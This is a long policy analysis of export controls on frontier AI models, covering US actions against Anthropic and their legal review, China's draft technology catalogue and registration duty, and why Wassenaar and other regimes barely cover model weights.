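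Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security made part of the administration's position general policy. FEDagent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption* reports that the memorandum lets agencies end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its objectives. A government can reasonably choose suppliers that accept its terms. Anthropic's critics in the Pentagon argued that a company should not be able to decide how the armed forces use a tool they have bought. But the June 12 order went further than ending a contract, because Anthropic lost all the users of two models rather than one customer.

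Anthropic challenged two designations in court. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models after delivery was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

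The dispute makes retaliation a plausible motive for the June order but does not prove it. Officials acted after a specific report from Amazon, and they withdrew the order within three weeks while the Pentagon dispute continued. They also asked OpenAI, which had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon, to limit a release. That suggests a wider worry about the cyber abilities of new models. Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably see personal animosity as a factor, but his argument is about the lack of any trusted process, which would be a problem even if every official had acted in good faith.

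The case for using controls as leverage is weaker than the case for using them in an emergency. Congress stated in ECRA that the United States should use export controls only to the extent necessary to protect national security or to further foreign policy. Pressing a company to report security incidents promptly may serve national security, but cutting off its foreign customers is a strange penalty for late reporting. The threat also makes it less clear whether a company is acting voluntarily when it signs the September accord or agrees to delay a release, because it knows that the officials making the request have talked about export controls as a punishment.

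Defenders of the June order can give good reasons for speed and secrecy. An AI model can reach millions of people on the day of its release, so a comment period of several months would be useless if officials learn that someone has found a way to turn it into a hacking tool. Publishing the evidence could also teach others the technique or expose an intelligence source. The classified tests in the June 2 order reflect the same concern.

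These reasons support a fast first decision, but they do not explain why the order had no end date or why there were no published criteria for the exemptions two weeks later. BIS already has an emergency power with better limits. It can issue a temporary denial order against a company without warning to prevent an imminent violation, but the order lasts at most 180 days unless BIS renews it, and the company can contest a renewal and appeal. BIS could not have used that power against Anthropic without evidence of a violation, but the procedure shows that officials can act within hours and still have to justify their decision later.

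### What a court could review

ECRA exempts most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, so BIS can issue rules without first publishing a proposal and taking comments. It relied on this exemption for both the January and November rules. Companies also lose the usual way to challenge an agency's decision in court as arbitrary or unsupported by evidence.

Companies can still bring two kinds of claim. They can argue that an order violates the Constitution, as Anthropic did successfully in California over the Pentagon's designation. They can also argue that the agency had no legal power to act at all, but courts rarely accept this, and the Supreme Court described such claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass" in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a clothing manufacturer based in China argued that BIS had no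 power to restrict it over alleged human rights abuses. The federal appeals court in Washington declined to block the restriction because the company had not shown a violation as clear as such a claim requires.

In a dispute over hosted access, a judge who read ECRA afresh would probably conclude that a foreigner's prompt is not an export. Under this standard, however, the same judge might leave the order in place if the government's reading was wrong but not clearly wrong. A developer may therefore have a better chance with a constitutional claim based on free speech or retaliation, even though the export-law argument is stronger on its merits.

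A developer could also ignore the order and defend itself if the government brought a case, but few would risk it, since a willful violation of ECRA can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. The remaining option is to appeal within the department to the under secretary who heads BIS, currently Jeffrey Kessler. Anthropic would therefore have been asking him to overrule his own superior.

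### What Congress can see and do

The public learns little about individual licensing decisions. ECRA requires the department to keep license applications and related information confidential unless the Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. Companies have good reasons to want confidentiality, because an application can reveal their customers, prices and product plans. But it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether officials treat similar companies alike.

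Congress has a right to more information, because the Commerce Department may not use the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) to withhold information from it. The department must also give license information to a committee with jurisdiction if the committee's chair or senior minority-party member asks. Committee members generally have to keep confidential material secret, so a senator who thinks an exemption looks unfair may be unable to explain why in public.

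Congress can't veto an individual decision on a dual-use export. For major arms sales, by contrast, the President has to notify Congress in advance, and lawmakers can vote to block the sale. ECRA requires advance notice only of changes to the regulations, and an is-informed letter doesn't change them. Lutnick could therefore send all three June letters without formally notifying any committee.

Lawmakers have mostly used letters and hearings. On June 11, the day before the first letter to Anthropic, the Senate Banking Committee heard testimony on export controls and competition with China from Feith, a former official at the Hudson Institute think tank. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked in June for hearings with Lutnick and Bessent. She argued that voluntary review gave AI companies a "free pass," and that loopholes in the chip controls might have let advanced chips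 reach companies with military ties in China, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. Her complaint differed from Anthropic's because she wanted stricter rules for developers. Representative Sam Liccardo wrote to the department about the frontier model controls on June 18.

A committee's minority members can ask for a hearing, but the chair decides whether to hold it. This will matter less to Warren once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Lutnick is due before the Banking Committee on December 17, 2026, amid an investigation into whether Nvidia's chips reached China through a company called Megaspeed. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) expect many more hearings and subpoenas in 2027.

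Hearings can embarrass an official, but they do not set the missing standards. Rasser proposes a statutory agency to review the security of frontier models, with its own emergency powers and safeguards against capture by industry or politicians. He expects critics to object that companies would capture the agency, and replies that the existing arrangement is already open to capture, since the government acted in June on one company's unvalidated claims about another's product. This is a persuasive criticism of the June action, although a permanent agency would give companies a fixed body to lobby.

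Three proposals before Congress in early December, none of them law, would put a new regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them. It is still a discussion draft and is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

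The SAFE draft would give the Commerce Secretary the power to halt a model by emergency order almost as soon as it became law, while most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. For more than a year, the Secretary could therefore have a clear statutory power to stop a release without most of the new safety regime in place.

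## How does China control the export of its models?

China controls technology exports mainly through a public list, the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Frontier models appear only in a draft revision, which the government does not seem to have adopted as of early December 2026. In the meantime, companies must register certain exports of the technologies in the draft. Chinese officials plan to leave hosted access unrestricted and have been clearer on this point than American officials, but they have said nothing about foreign employees.

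### The catalogue and its two classes

The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology jointly maintain the catalogue, which covers far more than computing. In July 2025 they removed traditional Chinese architectural techniques and added methods for making battery cathodes and extracting lithium and gallium, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*.

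Nobody may export a technology in the prohibited class, and exporting one in the restricted class requires a license. The procedure for reviewing license applications is in China's regulations on technology trade and a set of ministry rules from 2009. The catalogue does not explain it, as CSET, a Georgetown University research center that translated the 2025 version, points out. A company applies to the commerce department of its province, which reviews the commercial side while the province's science and technology department reviews the technical side. They have 30 working days to do so. If they approve, the company receives a letter of intent, which it must have before it begins substantive negotiations with the foreign customer and signs a contract. It then submits the contract, and officials have another 15 working days to decide on the license.

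The reviewers consider whether the export would endanger national security and whether it fits China's trade, industrial and science policies. This gives them wider grounds for refusal than ECRA gives American officials, who are supposed to restrict exports only for national security or foreign policy. A Chinese official could refuse a license mainly because the export would help a foreign competitor.

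Dual-use technology falls under a separate system, according to the ministries' notice *关于调整发布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (Ministry of Commerce, 2025). The Export Control Law of 2020 governs such technology.

In August 2020, President Trump ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app TikTok. Later that month, the ministries added personalized recommendation based on data analysis and interactive AI interfaces to the catalogue's restricted class. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to include its recommendation algorithm in a sale. The new entries covered particular functions, and a company could train and export a large language model without necessarily using either.

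### What took effect on October 16, 2026

In June 2026, officials began holding closed meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on foreign access to advanced models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports that the options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The Financial Times reported in July that the Commerce Ministry was also consulting companies about training data and chip designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026).

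On October 16, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry published Announcement No. 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of export-controlled technologies. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The AI group covers large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Of the 40 technologies, 14 would be prohibited from export and 26 restricted. The public could comment until November 15.

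The ministries also created a registration duty, and this part was not a proposal. It took effect the day they published it and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, reported the announcement under a headline that fits the registration duty but not the list. An exporter of any of the 40 technologies has to register beforehand if it:

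- transfers ownership to someone abroad;
- licenses technology in China for use abroad;
- comes under foreign ownership or control, so that its technology does too;
- receives a notice from the Commerce Ministry telling it to register.

The exporter gives its own details and the recipient's, along with the destination, the technology, its purpose and the expected price. It has to judge for itself whether its technology is on the draft list. Exports already under way are also covered.

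This registration requirement is much lighter than a license requirement. Exporters do not have to wait for approval, and the announcement contains no penalty for failing to register. Even a technology that the ministries propose to prohibit can apparently still leave China after registration, unless another law forbids it. The ministry's power to send notices resembles the American is-informed letter, but a notice under No. 48 only obliges a company to report an export, not to get a license.

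### Which models would need a license

According to secondary accounts of the draft's technical annex, a model's weights would enter the restricted class if the model reached either 10^26 operations of training compute, the same threshold BIS chose in 2025, or 2 trillion parameters. The annex reportedly includes a third alternative test, so a model below both thresholds might still be restricted.

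The parameter test matters more for Chinese developers, because many of them build models in which only a small part works on each token. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 had 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion were active at a time, and that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

operations, about a thirtieth of the compute threshold. V3 is also well below 2 trillion parameters. Now suppose a laboratory builds a model with 2.5 trillion parameters, keeps 50 billion active and trains it on 30 trillion tokens. Training takes 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold, but the model would be restricted for its size.

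Some Chinese models are already that large. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open model in the world when it came out in July 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 has 3.5 trillion, according to TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*. That article also attributes Anthropic's Mythos 5 to OpenAI, so its numbers may be unreliable, but its figure for Qwen would have to be more than 75 percent too high for the model to fall below the threshold. If the annex counts total parameters, both models exceed the threshold, but Kimi K3 would still not be controlled because its weights are already public.

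Parameter count is a cruder measure than compute, because a model with 1.9 trillion parameters could outperform a larger one if its developer trained it for longer. The 2025 American rule adjusted automatically as open models improved, but the Chinese ministries would have to amend the list. They have promised to remove technologies that are no longer advanced.

Other entries depend on what a technology does. In an interview published as Phoenix News's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a ministry spokesperson said, for example, that the ministries would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. The state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists as prohibited the core technology of large models trained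 on key sensitive national data, and agents that serve critical infrastructure, defense and core government work.

The cyber entries could be the most important part of the draft. Any good general-purpose coding model can look for vulnerabilities, and many can write malicious code if their safeguards fail. If officials applied these entries to general models, the size thresholds would hardly matter, and some models could not legally leave China at all. The spokesperson described the draft as precise and limited, which suggests officials have specialized tools in mind, but said only that most entries have specific technical criteria.

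### Open weights, hosted access, staff and subsidiaries

The spokesperson explained how officials would treat the main ways of providing a restricted model once the revised catalogue takes effect.

| What the Chinese company does | Planned treatment |
|---|---|
| Answers foreign users' prompts through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Puts a lightweight version on a user's own device | Outside the controls |
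| Installs the model on a customer's servers abroad | License required |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | License required, but may be automatic |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | License required, but automatic |
| Keeps offering weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| Lets a foreign engineer in China work with the weights | Not addressed |

The spokesperson's test for all of these is whether restricted technology leaves China. A customer in Brazil who sends prompts to a server in Hangzhou receives only answers, so the company needs no license. BIS took the same view of remote software in its old advisory opinions, but Lutnick departed from it in June. To serve that customer from a data center in São Paulo, the company would first have to export the weights, which the controls cover. Neither the announcement nor the spokesperson mentioned distillation.

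China treats open-weight publication leniently but still controls it. The spokesperson promised an automatic license for open-sourcing AI technology and said that companies would "basically" be able to export as soon as they filed. Weights leave the catalogue's scope once they are public, so the government can stop a release only before it happens. An American developer can publish weights without permission or a filing, while a Chinese developer would depend on officials continuing to issue automatic licenses. The ministries have not explained when they could refuse a license, how quickly they must respond, or whether open-sourcing could ever be lawful for a technology in the prohibited class, which normally cannot be licensed.

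It is also unclear whether a laboratory now has to register before it publishes new weights. An open license allows people abroad to use the technology, so the second registration trigger arguably applies. The ministries excluded only technology already in the public domain. But the form has fields for a recipient, a destination and a price, and a public release has no particular recipient and usually no price.

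For foreign staff, the best guide is the general regulation on technology trade, which defines an export as a transfer from inside China to outside it. Under that definition, an Indian engineer who inspects a model's weights in Shanghai has not received an export, so the company would not face an equivalent of the American deemed export rule. Taking a copy home to India would be an export. The Export Control Law is stricter because it also applies when a Chinese company provides a controlled item to a foreign person. If the government classified a model as a dual-use item, giving foreign staff access to it inside China might require a license.

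Overseas subsidiaries get no blanket exemption. A parent company that licenses a listed technology to its subsidiary in Singapore would seem to have to register, because it is licensing the technology for use abroad. The revised catalogue would make automatic licenses available for computing centers that Chinese companies build and run themselves abroad, because officials say the risk is easier to control there than on a customer's servers. They have not said what rules would apply after the export, such as whether the Singapore subsidiary would need permission to pass its copy to a Malaysian company. American law covers such reexports explicitly.

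The ministries would also grant automatic licenses for sending chip designs to foreign factories, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards. The spokesperson promised more help for technology sharing among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, but gave no details. This could become a preference for member countries like the one BIS gave its 18 partners in 2025.

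### Since the comment period closed

The ministries do not appear to have published a final list, a summary of the comments or a timetable since November 15. They published the draft of an earlier revision at the end of 2022 and adopted it on December 21, 2023. Another draft, from January 2025, took about six months to adopt. The registration duty has no end date of its own, so it could last for much of 2027.

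The draft may also shrink. Duan, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *因时而变*, a client note from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, found that the ministries cut the catalogue from 164 entries to 134 in the 2023 revision. After hearing from industry, the ministries also narrowed or clarified several of the new entries on frontier technologies that they had proposed in that revision's draft.

There is little public evidence of how Chinese laboratories have responded. None of the main open-weight developers appears to have announced that it would stop publishing. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available for download on October 22, six days after the announcement. The new duty therefore did not immediately stop open releases, but Z.ai could have settled its plans long before. The companies may have objected privately,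 since the ministries say they consulted the major ones before publishing the draft. Foreign customers have been more openly nervous. China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) warned that the proposals could affect foreign companies' access to key technologies.

### Why Beijing might want these controls

The ministry justifies the controls on security grounds. Its spokesperson said criminals or other hostile groups could use the listed cyber tools against infrastructure, defense and government systems, and that controls would help keep AI under human control. The spokesperson also called the revision routine and denied that it was aimed at any country. The security explanation fits the entries on malicious code and sensitive data well, but it fits less well with a size threshold that applies regardless of what a model can do, or with the 12 solar technologies, although the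 ministry cites their growing use in spacecraft and defense.

Chinese analysts quoted by Global Times emphasized keeping core technology at home, arguing that China used to depend on imported technology but now exports it too, so it has more to protect. The registration trigger for foreign takeovers supports this reading, because a foreign buyer can acquire a start-up's models and know-how without anyone sending a file abroad. But nothing in the announcement restricts researchers from taking jobs overseas, so any effect on talent would be indirect. The promise of automatic licenses for companies that release their weights to everyone also makes it unlikely that the government's main aim is to keep models at home.

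A third view is that Beijing wants leverage over Washington. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the draft as part of the competition between the two governments, and Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) calls it China's answer to American chip controls. The closed meetings also began in the month when Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models, though no public evidence connects the two. Catherine Thorbecke makes this argument most convincingly in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026). She argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off foreign users, though it is not doing so now. The threat has some force because start-ups and research institutions around the world now rely on Chinese open-weight models.

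The security and bargaining explanations are compatible. Two months before the draft, Webster (2026) wrote in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese leaders recognize the tension between development and security but insist on having both. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness" and then for keeping AI secure and controllable. Automatic licensing serves both aims. It lets laboratories keep publishing, and if officials later decide that a model is too dangerous or too valuable to give away, they could withhold its license without building a new control system.

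## Why do international export control regimes barely cover AI models?

The United States and China each acted alone in writing their rules on models. States that want to coordinate export controls usually work through one of four informal groups, each with its own control list. Three of these, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and the Australia Group, cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that carry them. The fourth, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers conventional arms and dual-use items in general, so a shared rule on frontier models would most naturally belong there.

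The Wassenaar Arrangement's control list has no entry for model weights. The main reason is probably that the two countries that supply frontier models each see the other as the main threat, while most Wassenaar members have no such models to control.

### How the Wassenaar Arrangement works

Wassenaar replaced the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), through which the United States and its allies kept strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. Any COCOM member could block another member's sale of a listed item. After the Soviet Union collapsed, COCOM's 17 members began negotiating a successor in November 1993, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. States agreed to establish Wassenaar in December 1995, and Russia was one of the founders.

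There are now 42 members, including the United States, Russia, India, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and every EU country except Cyprus. China, Israel, Singapore and Taiwan are not members.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement change its control list by consensus, so any one of them can block a new entry. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that adding an item can take up to three years even in favorable circumstances, partly because members usually have only one chance a year to do so. The arrangement also will not be "directed against any state or group of states," according to its founding document. American controls on advanced chips single out China, so the United States could not have put them on the list in that form.

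The list isn't binding. Each member writes it into its own law, at its own pace, and decides for itself whether to grant a license. Members can make national exemptions even for the items they consider most sensitive. An archived US Commerce Department page, *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, explains that companies could export some of these items under American license exceptions, though the government promised to share information about the shipments. If one member refuses a sale and another then approves it, the second generally only has to report this to the others. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) classes the arrangement as soft law that depends on transparency and peer pressure.

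### Does any entry cover model weights?

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on the current list in December 2025. That year's changes concerned lasers, imaging sensors, parachutes and similar items, according to the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), which does not mention AI.

The EU copies the four groups' lists into its own law, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) contains the full text of the computing entries. None of these entries mentions model weights. An entry on "neural computers" covers hardware that can itself adjust the weights and connections between its components, so it does not apply to a language model running on ordinary AI chips.

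Weights could still be controlled indirectly, as software or technology for some other item on the list. They fit the definition of software badly, because software consists of programs, or sequences of instructions, and weights are numbers that a program uses. They fit the definition of technology better, because it contains the word "models," as the American definition does, and also mentions "algorithms." But the list controls technology only if it is "required" for a controlled item, meaning "peculiarly responsible" for the performance that makes the item sensitive.

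Kolja Brockmann applies these tests to machine learning in a background paper for SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict. Basic machine-learning algorithms would usually fail the "required" test because they have so many uses. A model trained on data collected and labeled for a military purpose is more likely to pass. If an arms company trained a small model on its own sonar recordings, and the model brought a sonar up to a controlled level of performance, the company would probably need a license to export the model. A frontier model might help an engineer design the same sonar, but it would help equally with tax returns, so it is not "peculiarly responsible" for the result. The list can therefore cover a narrow military model but not a far more capable general one.

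The entries on hacking tools come closest to covering frontier models. One covers software "specially designed or modified" to generate, control or deliver intrusion software, which evades or defeats a computer's defenses in order to take data or run outside instructions. A general coding model can write intrusion software, but its developer did not specially design it to. If a company retrained the same model to produce malware and sold it for that purpose, officials would have a good argument that it had been "modified" and required a license.

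Open-weight models have a further exemption. The general notes to the list exempt software and technology "in the public domain," which the Commission's text defines as available without restrictions on further dissemination. Copyright restrictions do not count, so a model probably qualifies even if its license limits some commercial uses. Another note exempts software sold at retail for users to install themselves. Closed frontier models don't qualify, because customers use them through an account and don't receive a copy to install.

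### What Europe, Japan and South Korea could do alone

Wassenaar members can control more than the list requires. The EU's main export control law, *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), treats sending software or technology outside the EU electronically as an export, and also making it available in electronic form to someone outside the EU. A French developer that copied its model's weights to a server in Brazil would be exporting them, but it would not normally need a license because the weights are not on the list.

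The regulation's catch-all clauses can require a license for an unlisted item because of its intended use, such as weapons of mass destruction, military use in a country under an arms embargo, or, for surveillance tools, internal repression or serious human rights abuses. National authorities can trigger a clause by informing the exporter, much as BIS does with an is-informed letter, but only for the uses in the regulation. An exporter that knows of such a use must report it. Flanders and Wallonia go further and require a license for unlisted items if the exporter has grounds to suspect certain prohibited uses (Official Journal of the EU, 2026).

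A European government could not easily use these clauses to copy the June order against Anthropic, since an ordinary Canadian user has no prohibited purpose. The clauses may not even cover sales to the Chinese military, because the EU's arms embargo on China rests on a 1989 political declaration, and the regulation defines an embargo by reference to formal decisions.

Article 9 is more flexible because it lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used it in 2023 to restrict chipmaking equipment. Finland's national list covers high-performance AI chips and related computers and technology (Lester, 2026, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*). A member state could add model weights in the same way, but none appears to have done so.

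If the EU listed weights, many exports could probably continue under general authorizations, which resemble American license exceptions. One covers most listed items sent to close partners such as Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another lets companies share software and technology for product development with their subsidiaries in certain countries, including India and Brazil.

The United Kingdom kept a version of the EU system after Brexit. It has since extended its military end-use control to China, so the government can require a license for unlisted items by informing the exporter. Japan controls technology transfers under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, and South Korea under its Foreign Trade Act. Both have catch-all controls. They can also restrict particular foreign buyers, though CSIS considers their powers to do so more limited than those of the United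 States. Japan's list of such buyers, for example, contains only organizations linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.

| | Sending weights abroad | Letting a foreign engineer work with them at home | Answering a foreign user's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Export, but a license only under a catch-all clause or national list | Not an export, though rules on technical assistance may apply to a prohibited use | No specific rule |
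| United Kingdom | Export, but a license only under an end-use control | Generally not an export, with exceptions for weapons of mass destruction | No specific rule |
| Japan | Controlled transfer, but a license only under a catch-all clause | Usually free for resident staff, unless a foreign government has strong influence over them | No specific rule |
| South Korea | Controlled transfer, but a license only under a catch-all clause | Can count as a transfer to a foreigner | No specific rule |

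None of the four appears to have published a rule that treats an ordinary prompt as an export of the model. An official might argue that letting someone run software remotely makes it available to them, but this would matter only if the model were a controlled item, and at present it usually isn't.

### Encryption: strict licenses, then reports

Governments have tried to control widely used software before. Until 1996 the US State Department licensed most encryption software as a munition. It let companies export mass-market products fairly easily if the secret key was no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,500 times as much work to break as a 40-bit one. American companies sold weaker versions of their products abroad than at home.

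The weak versions soon became hard to defend. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez used spare computers to break a message that Netscape's browser had encrypted with a 40-bit key. It took eight days. In 1996 the Clinton administration moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department and allowed 56-bit exports for two years if companies worked on systems that would let the government recover keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days.

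Washington also tried to get other supplier countries to adopt controls. In December 1998 Wassenaar members agreed to restrict mass-market encryption above 64 bits and to stop controlling weaker products. The agreement did not last, partly because buyers had many alternatives. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in 1999. In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after one technical review, and Wassenaar members dropped the 64-bit limit later that year.

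Strong encryption is still on the control list, but governments allow most of it to be exported under exemptions. In the United States, some exporters have to send BIS an annual report on their products or half-yearly reports on sales. Publishing standard encryption source code no longer requires a notice. China's registration requirement for AI exports is a similar compromise.

The encryption precedent suggests that controls on software fail once foreign alternatives are good enough. This applies well to models a year or two behind the frontier, but less well to the newest closed models, which have few substitutes. Encryption also mainly protected its users, and officials feared it would stop them from reading messages. A frontier model that can break into networks poses a more direct danger, so governments may accept greater drawbacks to control it.

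### Intrusion software: a control that caught defenders

In 2013 Wassenaar members added controls on intrusion software, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments. The entries covered the systems and software used to create, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. Members tried to avoid controlling the malicious code itself, since victims and researchers handle it all the time.

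The distinction failed in practice because defenders develop intrusion software too. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes a program that exploits it, to prove the flaw is real, and explains to the manufacturer how the program works. If the manufacturer is abroad, that explanation could count as an export of controlled technology. Companies that test their clients' security also use tools that generate and deliver attacks. A multinational company might even have needed licenses for its security staff in different countries to discuss a flaw.

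In May 2015, BIS proposed a rule to put the controls into American law. The rule would have required a license for every destination except Canada, with a presumption of denial for some products that used previously unknown flaws. The agency received almost 300 comments, many of them critical. Google warned that it might need thousands of licenses. Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of uncertainty about the rules. BIS did not adopt the proposal, and the United States asked the other members to renegotiate.

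Members agreed on most of the changes in December 2017. In the version the European Commission has since put into EU law, the technology controls do not apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response," which cover sharing information with people who are fixing a flaw or dealing with an attack. Authorized software updates are also exempt. Members changed the broad phrase about communicating with intrusion software to "command and control." BIS did not put the revised entries into effect until March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

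A control on a frontier model's cyber abilities would run into the same difficulty. Anthropic defended Fable 5 in June by saying that Amazon's technique had elicited routine defensive work, but the same answer about a flaw can help attackers as well as defenders. The 2017 exemptions addressed this by considering why someone was sharing information, but with a hosted model, the only evidence of purpose is usually what the user says.

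### Coordinated controls outside Wassenaar

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made consensus harder. EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025) reports that Russia has since vetoed new dual-use listings, effectively stalling progress. Members have continued to adjust existing entries, including those for lasers and sensors in 2025.

Other members responded by adopting similar controls at home, an approach sometimes called "Wassenaar minus one." Their stated reasons differ somewhat. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* quotes the United Kingdom as aiming to "address weaknesses in the multilateral system," while Japan wants to "supplement" it.

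In September 2024 BIS issued controls on quantum computers, advanced chipmaking tools, metal 3D printers and related technology. To encourage other governments to do the same, it created a license exception called Implemented Export Controls. The exception works item by item. Once BIS judges that Japan has a matching control on quantum computers, for instance, an American company can ship one there without applying for a license, but it still needs a license to ship the same computer to a country without a matching control. This gives governments a commercial reason to adopt the controls. BIS decides which countries' rules qualify, and no Wassenaar vote is needed.

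The EU followed in 2025. On May 23, its member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, and in November the Commission added a "500 series" of entries to the common list. According to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, these entries covered risks on which the international groups could not agree unanimously. The United Kingdom adopted similar entries from December 16, 2025. *Check your material master* (2026), by the German software company AEB, reports that the latest EU list took effect on November 20, 2026, and covers more chips and chipmaking equipment.

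One of the 2025 EU entries covers AI chips with a total processing performance of 6,000 or more. The formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the number of trillions of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform each second, and the bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. A chip that does 375 trillion steps a second on 8-bit numbers scores 2 × 375 × 8 = 6,000. The Commission's note gives 150 trillion steps on 16-bit numbers as another way to reach the threshold, but that comes to only 4,800. This is the American threshold for chip exports to China, so the drafters seem to have adapted an American example without correcting the arithmetic.

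American and European officials have agreed on controls for chips, sometimes down to the wording, but not on controls for model weights. BIS did not include weights in its 2024 package, the EU's 2025 list has no entry for them, and neither AEB nor The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) mentions them among the latest additions.

### Does trade law limit these controls?

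World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid governments to restrict exports of goods through licenses or quotas. But a country cut off from a product has little chance of winning a case, because the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances. These include trade that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment, and war or another emergency in international relations.

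The United States has long argued that each government can judge for itself whether the security exception applies, but WTO panels disagree. In 2019 a panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that it could check whether an emergency existed, although the government had wide freedom to decide what the emergency required. In 2022 other panels rejected American security arguments for tariffs on steel and aluminum. The United States appealed, and the rulings have no legal force because the WTO's appeals body has lacked the judges to hear cases since December 2019.

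China formally complained about American chip controls in December 2022 but does not appear to have taken the case to a panel. South Korea obtained a panel against Japan's 2019 controls on three chipmaking materials but dropped the case in 2023, before the panel ruled, as the two governments repaired their relations.

A complaint about models would also be harder to bring because it is unclear whether a file of weights is a good. Hosted access is more naturally a service, but the WTO's agreement on services mainly protects foreign suppliers, not foreign customers. Canada would struggle to identify an obligation that the United States broke when Canadians lost access to Fable 5 in June. The services agreement also has its own security exception. Governments have to give some security reason for restrictions, so trade law may still discourage openly commercial ones, but it does not explain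 why states have so few shared rules on models.

### Why the gap exists

The nuclear and missile groups also depend on voluntary cooperation but have detailed and fairly durable controls, so they help distinguish between the possible explanations.

| | Nuclear Suppliers Group | MTCR | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 1975, after India's first nuclear test | 1987 | 1996 |
| Founders | Seven, including the United States and the Soviet Union | Seven Western powers, including Japan | 33, including the United States and Russia |
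| Decisions | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus |
| Russia | Member | Member since 1995 | Member |
| China | Member since 2004 | Not a member, but has pledged to follow the guidelines | Not a member |
| Main purpose | Prevent the spread of nuclear weapons | Limit missiles that can deliver weapons of mass destruction | Prevent destabilizing build-ups of arms and related technology |

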